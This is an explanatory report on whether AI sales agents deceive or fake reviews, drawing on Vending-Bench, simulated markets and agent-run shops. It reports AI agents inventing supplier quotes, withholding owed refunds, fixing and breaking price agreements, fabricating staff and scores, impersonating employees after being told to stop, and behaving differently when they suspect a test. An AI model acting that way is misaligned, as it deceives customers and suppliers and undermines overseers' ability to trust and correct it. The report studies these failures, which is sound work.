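The market has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars, and it runs for 50 rounds. A "deceptive principal" controls three, six or nine of the sellers. These sellers all advertise cars in poor condition as better than they are, and their descriptions use five writing styles to look as if different people wrote them. After a purchase, the buyer, also a language model, votes the seller up or down or abstains. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When a deceptive seller's reputation drops below 0.3, a seller with a new name and a reputation of 0.8 replaces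 it.

Karten and colleagues, rather than Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which played the sellers, decided that the fraudster would sell only bad cars, describe them as good and replace its names at a fixed threshold. Gemini supplied the wording. The fraudster's role was therefore deceptive by design, although its exact instructions are unknown because the paper includes sample prompts for the agents meant to protect the market but none for the fraudster.

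The researchers present the fraud as one of two "emergent failure modes" in AI markets. The description suits the other one, in which competing firms cut their prices until most of them went bankrupt, without being told to. In the used-car market, only the buyers' response was emergent. The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue when it controlled three of the twelve sellers, and between 10% and 17% when it controlled nine. Buyers also bought less as the fraud spread, with bids falling from about ten per round to six.

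Karten and colleagues also tried to prevent the fraud by training buyers. They first prompted a buyer to compare each price with the item's claimed condition, check the seller's reputation and consult its own past purchases. With six fraudulent sellers, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a more suspicious buyer. They rewarded it for detecting fraudulent sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy.

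The trained buyer detected 92% of the fraudulent sellers, up from 88%. Detection varied between 87% and 95% during training, so the four-point gain could be mostly noise, although the researchers were adding more fraudulent sellers as training went on. Even if the gain is real, it means that the buyer learned to avoid fraudulent sellers. Nobody trained the seller to be honest, and it would have made little sense to test that with a seller whose role was to cheat.

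### Attacks on ratings and lies about products

A lie about a product misleads a buyer about one purchase, while an attack on the ratings damages the record that later buyers would use to find out which sellers lie. The simulations differ in which of these tactics they made possible and in who came up with them.

| Tactic | TruthMarketTwin | Yang and colleagues | Agent Bazaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a product | The rules allowed it, and the model chose when to use it | The prompt encouraged it, and the model chose the claims | The researchers assigned it to the fraudster |
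| Dropping an identity with bad ratings | The rules offered it, and the model chose when to use it | Impossible | A fixed rule did it |
| Inventing or buying good ratings | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Removing bad ratings | Only by dropping the identity | Impossible | Only by dropping the identity |

Dropping an identity is an attack on the ratings that hides what real customers said, and GPT-4o did it about ten times per run when given a function for it. Faking a review instead adds a customer who never existed. A seller who drops an identity also loses any good ratings it has earned, which it could keep if it bought reviews instead.

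That difference would have changed the outcome in Agent Bazaar. Honest sellers there had nearly perfect reputations, while the fraudster's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, because buyers voted on what they had received. If the fraudster could also have posed as customers, four fake upvotes for every genuine downvote would have kept each of its names at 0.8, the reputation of a newcomer, and it would never have needed to retire one. Buyers could then no longer have used the reputation score to avoid its cars.

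A model that lies about a car might well invent satisfied buyers too if it could, as ChatGPT did for the sneaker shop. But these simulations can't show how often models would do this. Models may have learned to treat a boast about a product as ordinary salesmanship and a forged review as fraud, or they may treat both as text that helps to sell.

Giving sellers a way to post ratings wouldn't be enough to find out whether they would fake them. In TruthMarketTwin, buyers bought everything regardless of ratings, so a seller that paid for good ratings would have wasted its money. Yang and colleagues' merchants lost sales when their ratings fell, which gave them a motive to fake some, but they could act only through the product listing. Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a whole business, allows a wider range of actions.

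## What do AI agents do when told to maximise a business's profit?

Some AI agents lie. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, several recent models invented price quotes to bargain with suppliers, broke promises to rivals or kept money they owed customers. Other models lied little or not at all in the same test, including the one with the highest earnings in results published up to September 2026. None of the published accounts describes an agent writing a customer review.

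### A year in charge of a vending machine

The San Francisco company Andon Labs built the test. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

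The agent also has to deal with simulated suppliers and customers. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, others go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately.

In TruthMarketTwin, the rules presented lying as one of two labels a seller could choose. A Vending-Bench agent writes its own emails, so it must invent any lie itself. In the terms used for Marta K., such a lie is goal-driven deception, because the model chose the tactic while pursuing a goal set by Andon Labs.

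The agent in Vending-Bench gets a long prompt. The version on Andon Labs' page first gives the agent a name, an employer and a location. It then sets the primary goal, to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year", and states that the agent will be "judged solely" on that balance. Press reports often give the goal as doing "whatever it takes". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) wrongly presents a single sentence with that phrase, about maximising the bank balance after a year, as the model's only instruction. Neither statement of the goal includes an instruction to lie or to be honest.

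### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record at the time with an average balance of $8,018. According to Inc., it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay, and it lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model congratulated itself at the end of the year on the money saved through "refund avoidance". In the Arena, it organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

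Price-fixing is misconduct that makes customers pay more, but it doesn't require telling them anything false. In these results, misconduct and deception don't always occur together.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that the company found none of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in earlier models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. The model also earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but this may be due to incompetence rather than honesty. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much cash as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left the machine mostly empty. According to a post on X listed by Backlist, Anthropic's documentation of the model explains the weaker result, and weak resistance to hostile agents was one of the model's faults.

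Honesty may still have cost Opus 4.8 money. Opus 4.7, one of the models that lied while bargaining, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Lying reappeared twelve days later in another Claude model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

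In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. Inc. Russia reports that it invented cheaper offers to push suppliers' prices down and deliberately ignored customers who were entitled to refunds, though it never lied to a customer directly. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. Both findings could be right, since a model can do well across a broad set of tests and still lie when negotiating.

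### A price agreement that pays to break

Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 running a vending machine alone, but some coverage combined this with its separate result in the Arena, where it competed against other agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the record balance partly to breaking agreements with rival agents, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) places the $11,182 in the competition. By TechFeed's figures, Opus 5 came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came last with about $3,200.

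GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price agreement. According to Inc. Russia, it persuaded the other two agents not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on them.

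The incentive to cheat is easy to calculate, because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they buy 90 bottles a day between three machines. If everyone keeps the agreement, each seller makes

30 × ($2.15 − $1.50) = $19.50

A seller that undercuts the others by one cent takes nearly all the sales and makes up to

90 × ($2.14 − $1.50) = $57.60

An agent with a profit goal has obvious reasons both to make the promise and to break it, although the gain lasts only until the rivals respond.

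Across six Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, so these counts don't measure how untrustworthy each model was. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games. It was already planning to undercut some of the agreed prices while negotiating them, so those promises were deceptive from the start.

### The highest earner didn't lie

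Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the same kind of bargaining in newer models from three companies. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met that definition repeatedly. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price, so the lie cut the cost of each soda by about a quarter.

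xAI's Grok 4.7 also misquoted prices to suppliers. It lied to rivals too, refused most refunds and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

The table shows the average balance of each model when it ran a machine alone, and whether Andon Labs found lies to suppliers.

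| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The six models that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723, and the three that didn't averaged $10,886. This comparison doesn't rule out that lying helps, because the models also differ in how well they plan and buy, and the table omits Opus 4.8, which was honest with suppliers and earned less than Opus 4.7. But a model can earn the most in this test without lying to suppliers.

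### Similar goals, different conduct

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 had a profit goal and did not lie, so the goal alone is not enough to make an agent lie. Since the models faced much the same task, the large differences between them must come mainly from how their developers trained them, or from chance.

Training seems to affect different kinds of misconduct separately. Opus 5 joined price-fixing in every Arena game. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The earlier Opus 4.8 fixed prices but didn't lie. The comparison between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is imperfect because they faced different rivals, which affects how often a chance to collude comes up, though a lack of opportunity can hardly explain thirty refusals. A developer that has trained a model to avoid one kind of misconduct can't assume it will avoid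 others, presumably including faking reviews.

Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it, and that they then find ways to justify the behaviour to themselves. That would make these lies partly learned deception. Vending-Bench can't confirm this because it tests only finished models. Its results show that training matters, but not which part was responsible.

These runs are also weaker evidence about the effect of the profit goal than the headlines suggest. No published run appears to leave that goal out, so we can't compare rates of lying with and without it. The content of the lies does suggest that the goal plays a part, since invented quotes lower costs and unpaid refunds save cash. The component experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of the goal's effect because it included such a comparison.

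### Did the prompt give permission?

An agent told to do "whatever it takes" could reasonably conclude that its operator doesn't mind how it makes money. Telling it that it will be "judged solely" on its balance has a similar effect, because honesty doesn't count towards the score. Some of the suppliers are also trying to cheat, which adds to the effect. On this view, Andon Labs asked for ruthlessness, and the instruction explains the lies better than the models' own tendencies do.

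Not every model lied when told to maximise profit. The prices GPT-5.5 quoted were accurate, and GPT-6 Astra, which was also honest, made more money than any model that lied. Both evidently pursued the goal within limits that nobody had stated. Similarly, a human manager told to do whatever it takes to save a shop would not usually take this as permission to forge a supplier's quote.

The objection still affects how far the results apply. An operator who writes a softer prompt, or one that mentions the firm's reputation, may see fewer lies. An operator who uses such a blunt instruction, knowing that the model tends to treat it as permission, is partly responsible for the tactic, as the seller in the lamp example was by April.

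### Agents that recognise the test

Models often work out that Vending-Bench is a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If an agent believes a supplier isn't real, lying to it is more like bluffing in a card game than committing fraud, so the results may exaggerate how often the agent would deceive a real person.

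Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave better. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected that the simulation might penalise it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. A model that is honest to avoid a penalty could be less honest when running a shop where it doesn't expect one.

An experiment on a different task suggests how large this effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a coding task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but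 it suggests that tests may now make the newest models look better behaved than they are.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own checks found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

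On Vending-Bench, Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested and recalled the published paper about the benchmark, including that each product has a built-in price sensitivity. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, says that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. Because it behaved so unlike a normal shopkeeper, its conduct in the test is a poor guide to what it would do with a real shop, whether or not it lied.

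Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers in Inc. Russia that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that current models reliably do. This is a good reason not to dismiss the lies, but not enough to assume the same rates in real businesses.

### What a handful of runs can show

Andon Labs ran each of the three September models six times alone and in four Arena games. A model that lied to a supplier in 30% of its runs would still have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of completing six runs without a lie, so a clean record could be luck. However, each run contains thousands of messages, giving the model many chances to lie, so a year without a lie is better evidence of honesty than a single honest answer.

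Comparisons between models are less certain. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing agreements in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. To account for this, Andon Labs compared the share of each model's emails that were about coordination, and found that Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

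The researchers concede that their test provides individual observations more than a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. No one outside Andon Labs has published a replication. The research group Epoch AI also lists the scores, but its *Vending-Bench 2* page takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

The small samples matter least for the claim that these models can lie for profit without being told to, because a single email is enough to establish it when the model's reasoning shows how it calculated the false prices.

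### The missing honesty rule

The effect of the goal's wording on lying in Vending-Bench is unknown, because Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published a run with a milder goal or an added instruction such as "Be truthful with suppliers and customers." It has varied how much some models reason before they act, but that doesn't change their instructions.

Yang and colleagues told their merchants to be honest, and the results suggest that such a rule would help somewhat but not reliably. The rule would conflict less directly with the goal in Vending-Bench, since an agent can haggle without inventing a price quote.

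The test would be affordable, at least for the cheaper models. Andon Labs says a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which lies to suppliers. Twenty runs with an honesty rule and twenty without would cost about $4,200, and would be enough to detect a large effect. Another twenty runs could replace "whatever it takes" with a plain request to run the business well, which would show how much of the lying depends on that phrase.

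### Lies to suppliers, rivals and customers

The evidence from Vending-Bench is about lies to suppliers, rivals and customers, not fake reviews. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that determine sales, and does not mention ratings. A fake review would probably have earned the agent nothing, so the lack of fake reviews isn't a sign of restraint. Refusing refunds was also safer than it would be in an online shop, where an angry customer can leave a one-star review.

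Some of the lies resemble a fake review more closely than the false product claims in the simulated markets did. Opus 5.5 had been a customer of its old distributor, and it lied about what that distributor had charged in order to influence someone else's decision. It had the real figures but gave more useful ones instead. However, it was speaking for itself in a private negotiation. To fake a review for its own machine, it would have had to invent another customer and publish that customer's words.

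An AI agent running a real business can have both the means and the motive to use deceptive review tactics. Anthropic has let Claude run a small shop in its office, and in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents set up businesses with public websites and compete for real profit.

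## Has a deployed sales system been shown to fake reviews on its own?

No public source appears to document a deployed sales system that faked a review without a person asking for it. Web and news searches found no case, and there is none in the accounts Anthropic and Andon Labs have published of the real shops and vending machines their agents run. The searches did not fully cover the public databases of AI incidents, which could still contain a case.

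Two incidents come close. In San Francisco, an AI shop manager left a review for contractors it had hired, although nothing suggests the review was false. In Stockholm, an AI café manager sent emails to officials under the names of employees who hadn't written them.

### Which sales systems could fake a review?

Much of the software that shops use to raise sales can't write text. A recommender selects which products to show a visitor and in what order, and an ad-bidding system sets how much to offer for each chance to show an ad. Either could end up rewarding fake reviews, for instance by promoting a product with an inflated rating because people click on it, but someone else must have faked the reviews first.

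An A/B test shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and compares the results. A bandit algorithm does this continuously and shifts traffic to whichever version performs best. Suppose the lamp page sells to 3% of visitors without Marta K.'s testimonial and to 4% with it. Splitting 10,000 visitors evenly produces 350 sales, while sending them all to the version with the testimonial produces 400. The algorithm would shift traffic to that version without any information about whether Marta K. exists, but it can only choose among versions that somebody has supplied.

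*banditd* (2026), a project from a three-day hackathon, uses a language model to write and test ads. The user enters a product's name, its price and a sentence about it. The agent looks up who buys such products and what other people say about them, writes four different ads, and spends more money on the one that performs best. The project's description doesn't mention testimonials, and a hackathon entry isn't evidence of common practice. Still, the model could invent a customer in one of the ads, and if that ad sold best, shoppers would see it more and more often. This wouldn't be learned deception in the sense used for Marta K., because the model wouldn't become more likely to invent customers.

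The table describes each kind of system in its basic form. Real products often combine several of them.

| System | Can it write text? | Can it publish text? | Can it reach a review platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | No | No, it orders what already exists | No |
| Ad bidding | No | It decides which existing ads appear | No |
| A/B test or bandit | No | Yes, from the versions supplied | No |
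| Review-request tool | Usually only from templates | It messages customers | Only through the customers it asks |
| Agent that writes ads or pages | Yes | Yes, if connected to the shop or ad account | Not usually |
| Store agent with a web browser | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has an account there |

An invented testimonial on the shop's own page counts as a fake review, so an agent can fake one without access to a review platform. Faking reviews on an outside platform is harder because the agent needs an account that the platform accepts, and usually several. Getting such accounts was also the expensive part for the human sellers on Amazon.

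### Asking only the satisfied customers

Review-request tools can mislead shoppers without any false text. Suppose that 80% of a shop's customers would give it an average of 4.6 stars, and the other 20% would give it 2.0. If the tool asks everyone and everyone replies, the average is

0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.08

If it asks only the satisfied customers, the average is 4.6. The shop gains half a star, and every review is a real customer's honest opinion.

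The tool doesn't have to identify the satisfied customers perfectly. If it asks a share *a* of the satisfied customers and a share *b* of the others, the average becomes

*R* = (0.8*a* × 4.6 + 0.2*b* × 2.0) / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*)

A tool that asks 90% of the satisfied customers and mistakenly asks 20% of the unhappy ones still gets 4.46 stars.

A simple optimiser could plausibly find this tactic by trial and error. It might start by sending review requests at random and recording the ratings. Customers who had returned a product or complained about a late delivery would tend to leave low ratings, so the tool would learn to stop sending them requests. Its owner might have chosen only the objective, a higher average rating, without considering which customers it would leave out.

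Which customers a tool asks for reviews depends heavily on its objective. A tool that maximises the number of reviews would ask everyone. One that maximises just the average rating would do best by asking only the happiest customer, so a sensible owner would also set a minimum number of reviews.

These reviews are real, but their average misleads a shopper who takes it for the opinion of customers in general. Marketers call the deliberate version "review gating". Because people already use it, finding it in a real tool wouldn't show that an algorithm had discovered it. No public study appears to have found a review-request tool that adopted the tactic without a person designing it in. Still, ordinary sales software could arrive at this more easily than at any other deceptive review tactic, because it requires no language model and no invented customers.

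### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which said its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products.

In the first phase, Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message customers on Slack. According to Anthropic, its email tool couldn't send real emails. Claudius therefore had no evident way to post a public review, and its customers were Anthropic's own staff, who had little need for reviews.

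Claudius did invent other things, but none of them served its profit goal. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, which made it harder to collect money. It described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

In the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave newer versions of Claude more tools and more pressure to sell. Claudius could now browse websites and create feedback forms, so it could have gathered opinions selectively. A second agent, acting as its chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Anthropic doesn't report any fake reviews or selective requests for feedback.

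The shop's main problem was that it was too generous to customers. Anthropic had introduced the chief executive partly to stop Claudius giving money away, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful. The newer models that refused refunds in Vending-Bench were running a simulated business, without real colleagues pleading for discounts, so the model's age isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

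### Invented staff and invented scores

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes misconduct in these deployments. In practically every case of deception, the agent made something up to please the person it was talking to.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, claimed to use a shopping tool that didn't exist, and made up a name and a list of inputs for it when an Andon Labs founder asked. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, told another founder that a four-person team reviewed its prices. When he asked for their names, it made up four, even though its reasoning included a reminder not to fabricate real names. It also summarised a safety inspection for which there was no document.

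The pricing team resembles Marta K. in that the model invented named people to reassure a customer, but the model was answering a direct question and wasn't trying to sell anything. Andon Labs found that reminding its agents of the profit goal helped them resist customers who were exploiting them. In these machines, trying to satisfy whoever was asking seems to have caused more trouble than pursuing sales.

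An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 produced something close to a fake rating. A customer asked it to put "trust" and "business" scores in every message, and it wrote scores of up to ten out of ten. It then ran a promotion that sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When it eventually asked its operator, Andon Labs, for guidance, it listed costs of about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, but also claimed "massive customer loyalty and trust (9-10/10 ratings)". No customer gave those ratings in the published extracts, and the agent seems to have presented its own scores as evidence of what customers felt. However, it made this claim to its operator, not to shoppers, and a customer had suggested the scores.

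People could also block messages these agents tried to send. One agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing algorithms for the vending business, and a reviewer stopped it. If a fake review had to pass the same check, it might never have been published.

### Luna's shop

The agents that followed in 2026 had more freedom. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market and handed it to an agent named Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna runs on Claude and received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna also has a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*.

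Reports differ on Luna's goal. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) says it was to turn a profit, while blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying it let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the shop. Either way, Luna had a commercial incentive to seek good publicity. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the shop lost about $13,000 early on and that Luna calculated it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

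The same report describes the only known review by a deployed store agent. Luna found contractors and painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. blooloop's account of the painters doesn't mention a review, and neither account gives the text of the review or where it appeared. If Luna described work it had commissioned and paid for, the review was genuine, although readers would probably have assumed that the customer was human. The review was also of another business, so it couldn't have raised the rating of Luna's own shop.

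The review suggests that a store agent can reach a review platform, but doing so repeatedly under different names would be harder. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, the agent says it controls the website, social media and email, among other things, but can't create accounts on discussion sites such as Hacker News. The post is the agent's own description of its powers, so it isn't reliable evidence of what they were.

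Luna could have faked reviews more easily on Andon Market's website. An archived copy of the home page from around May 2026 includes press headlines and a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but no customer testimonials. ChatGPT had added testimonials to some of the sneaker shop's pages, but one page without them can't show that newer models have stopped doing this. Andon Market also had real newspaper coverage to quote, and someone at Andon Labs could have edited the page. The promotional page for Bengt, an internal agent at Andon Labs, advertises "100%" autonomy and round-the-clock uptime, and it has no customer testimonials either.

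RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that Luna did trade a gift for publicity. A customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and Luna agreed to give them a free sweatshirt after negotiating. When an NBC reporter tried the same for a candle, Luna declined. The customer proposed the deal and had visited the shop, so the video wouldn't be a fake review. It could still mislead viewers if the customer hid the gift, and RetailWire doesn't say whether Luna asked for disclosure or for praise.

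OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that Luna also lied about its actions in the store. The summary doesn't mention reviews. An AI system wrote it, so it is better treated as a pointer to press reports than as a finding.

### Writing under somebody else's name

Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, came closer to review fraud by impersonating staff. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. After being told to stop, it did it again under another colleague's name.

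Lambency Detailing's fake reviews used the same basic deception, since the company attributed text it had generated to real customers. At Lambency a person chose to do this, whereas Mona apparently chose it while doing the routine work of opening a café. The emails show that an agent in a real business can adopt a false identity because it expects the identity to be useful, and can do so again after being told to stop, although they weren't reviews and weren't aimed at customers.

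The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that other agents had taken similar unsanctioned actions online during tests, including using fake identities.

An agent that can write emails as a colleague, as Mona did, therefore needs little more technical ability to write a fake review as a customer. It is less clear whether it would, because a model may treat signing a colleague's name as office routine but inventing a customer as fraud. Nobody seems to have put an agent like Mona in a position where fake reviews would clearly help it and recorded what it did.

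### How tests and warnings turn into reported cases

Some claims that AI already fakes reviews on its own come from experiments in which no customer was deceived. The clearest example is Heise's headline about AI deceiving customers with false reviews. The study behind it is the sneaker experiment, in which ChatGPT invented testimonials but no shopper saw them. Someone who read only the headline would think that AI had been caught cheating real shoppers.

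The World Economic Forum's *Why AI could be your business's toughest customer* (2017) described a neural network that generated reviews one character at a time after training on existing reviews. Its output was believable and seldom set off plagiarism detectors. The system learned to write fake reviews because researchers built it for that purpose, but it hadn't discovered that fake reviews increase sales. The article also said that real people weren't using the technology "yet". Repeating the story without that word wrongly suggests that people were already using it, and leaving out the researchers wrongly suggests that the system chose the tactic itself.

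Screenshots of real reviews can be misread too. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Generated Google Business Review Spam* shows Google reviews that include phrases such as "As an AI language model" and attributes them to spammers using AI tools. That is the most likely explanation, although a screenshot without the prompt can't prove it. One review begins by apologising for a bad experience with a garage-door company, which reads like ChatGPT's answer to a person who had described one. The review could be mistaken for the work of an unsupervised machine because evidently nobody read it before it went online.

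The word "bots" causes similar confusion. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes websites that sell fake reviews by coordinating either individuals or bots. Even when bots post the reviews, the sites' operators and clients have already chosen the tactic. People also asked for the fake app-store reviews described by Fortune (2024), which reported that the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify had found large numbers of AI-generated reviews of certain apps, some written by the makers of malicious apps with tools like ChatGPT.

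### No known cases among very few suitable shops

The lack of a documented case is limited evidence because most of the closely studied agents weren't in a position to fake reviews. The vending machines served office workers who didn't use star ratings to choose a machine, and Claudius at first couldn't contact the outside world. Luna, Mona and Bengt had much freer access to the web, but three agents are too few to support a low estimate of how often such agents fake reviews. Even if 60% of them would do so at some point, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the three did (0.4³). Nobody has reported that these three faked reviews, but the published accounts don't establish that they refrained.

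Andon Labs hasn't reported any fake reviews by its agents, which is some evidence that there weren't any. The company set up these businesses to find out how agents fail, and it has published embarrassing results, including Mona's impersonations. In a blog post quoted by Observer, its founders wrote of "monitoring every interaction" in such businesses. That may be optimistic, because according to the 2025 safety report, people couldn't check everything the agents wrote and the AI monitors often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. But a fake testimonial on a public website is easier to notice than a lie in a private message, so Andon Labs would probably have found one and had good reason to report it.

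An ordinary retailer whose page-writing tool invented a customer would gain nothing by announcing it, and might not know it had happened. The lack of reports from commercial shops is therefore weak evidence that such fakes are rare.

Anyone who claims that AI systems are already known to fake reviews in real shops to increase sales should be able to name the shop, the system and the instructions it received. No published account seems to give all three, which counts against the claim. The claim could soon become true, because an invented customer would be far more useful on the public websites of Make Me a Million-Bench than on an office fridge.

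## How can an investigator tell a person's instruction from a system's own choice?

An investigator needs records of what the people and the software did, and a copy of the system to run again. The records can prove that a seller asked for a fake review. If nobody asked for one, the records rarely show whether the sales goal, earlier training or the model's ordinary behaviour produced it. The investigator then has to repeat the task, changing one thing at a time, to find the cause.

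### Records and what each could prove

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's harmful act into three groups and matches each to the records that could reveal it. The groups are how developers built and trained the agent, the circumstances of the task, and errors the agent made in carrying it out. The table applies this approach to Marta K.'s lamp review and adds payment records. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives with every request.

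| Record | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's messages | She asked for a fake, or hinted at one | Whether she gave instructions elsewhere |
| System prompt and its edit history | What goal and limits the agent had, and who wrote them | Whether a particular line made a difference |
| Log of the agent's actions | Whether the agent or a person published the review | Whose idea it was |
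| Model version and settings | Which system to run again | The cause, until somebody runs it |
| Training data and rewards | Whether training favoured pages with invented customers | Whether the model already invented them |
| Payment and account records | Who bought reviews or opened the accounts | The origin of a fake on the shop's own page, which needs neither |

These records may not last long. Ezell and his colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Lambency Detailing posted fake reviews for two years, so a 30-day log would have covered only the last few reviews. Ezell and his colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases through users' accounts.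 It seems reasonable to treat publishing customer reviews as riskier work too.

### What timing and accounts can show

Without logs, investigators have to work from what is publicly visible. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried this on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents where some of them appeared to have founded a religion. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that irregular posting was a sign of a person stepping in. The measure was

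coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

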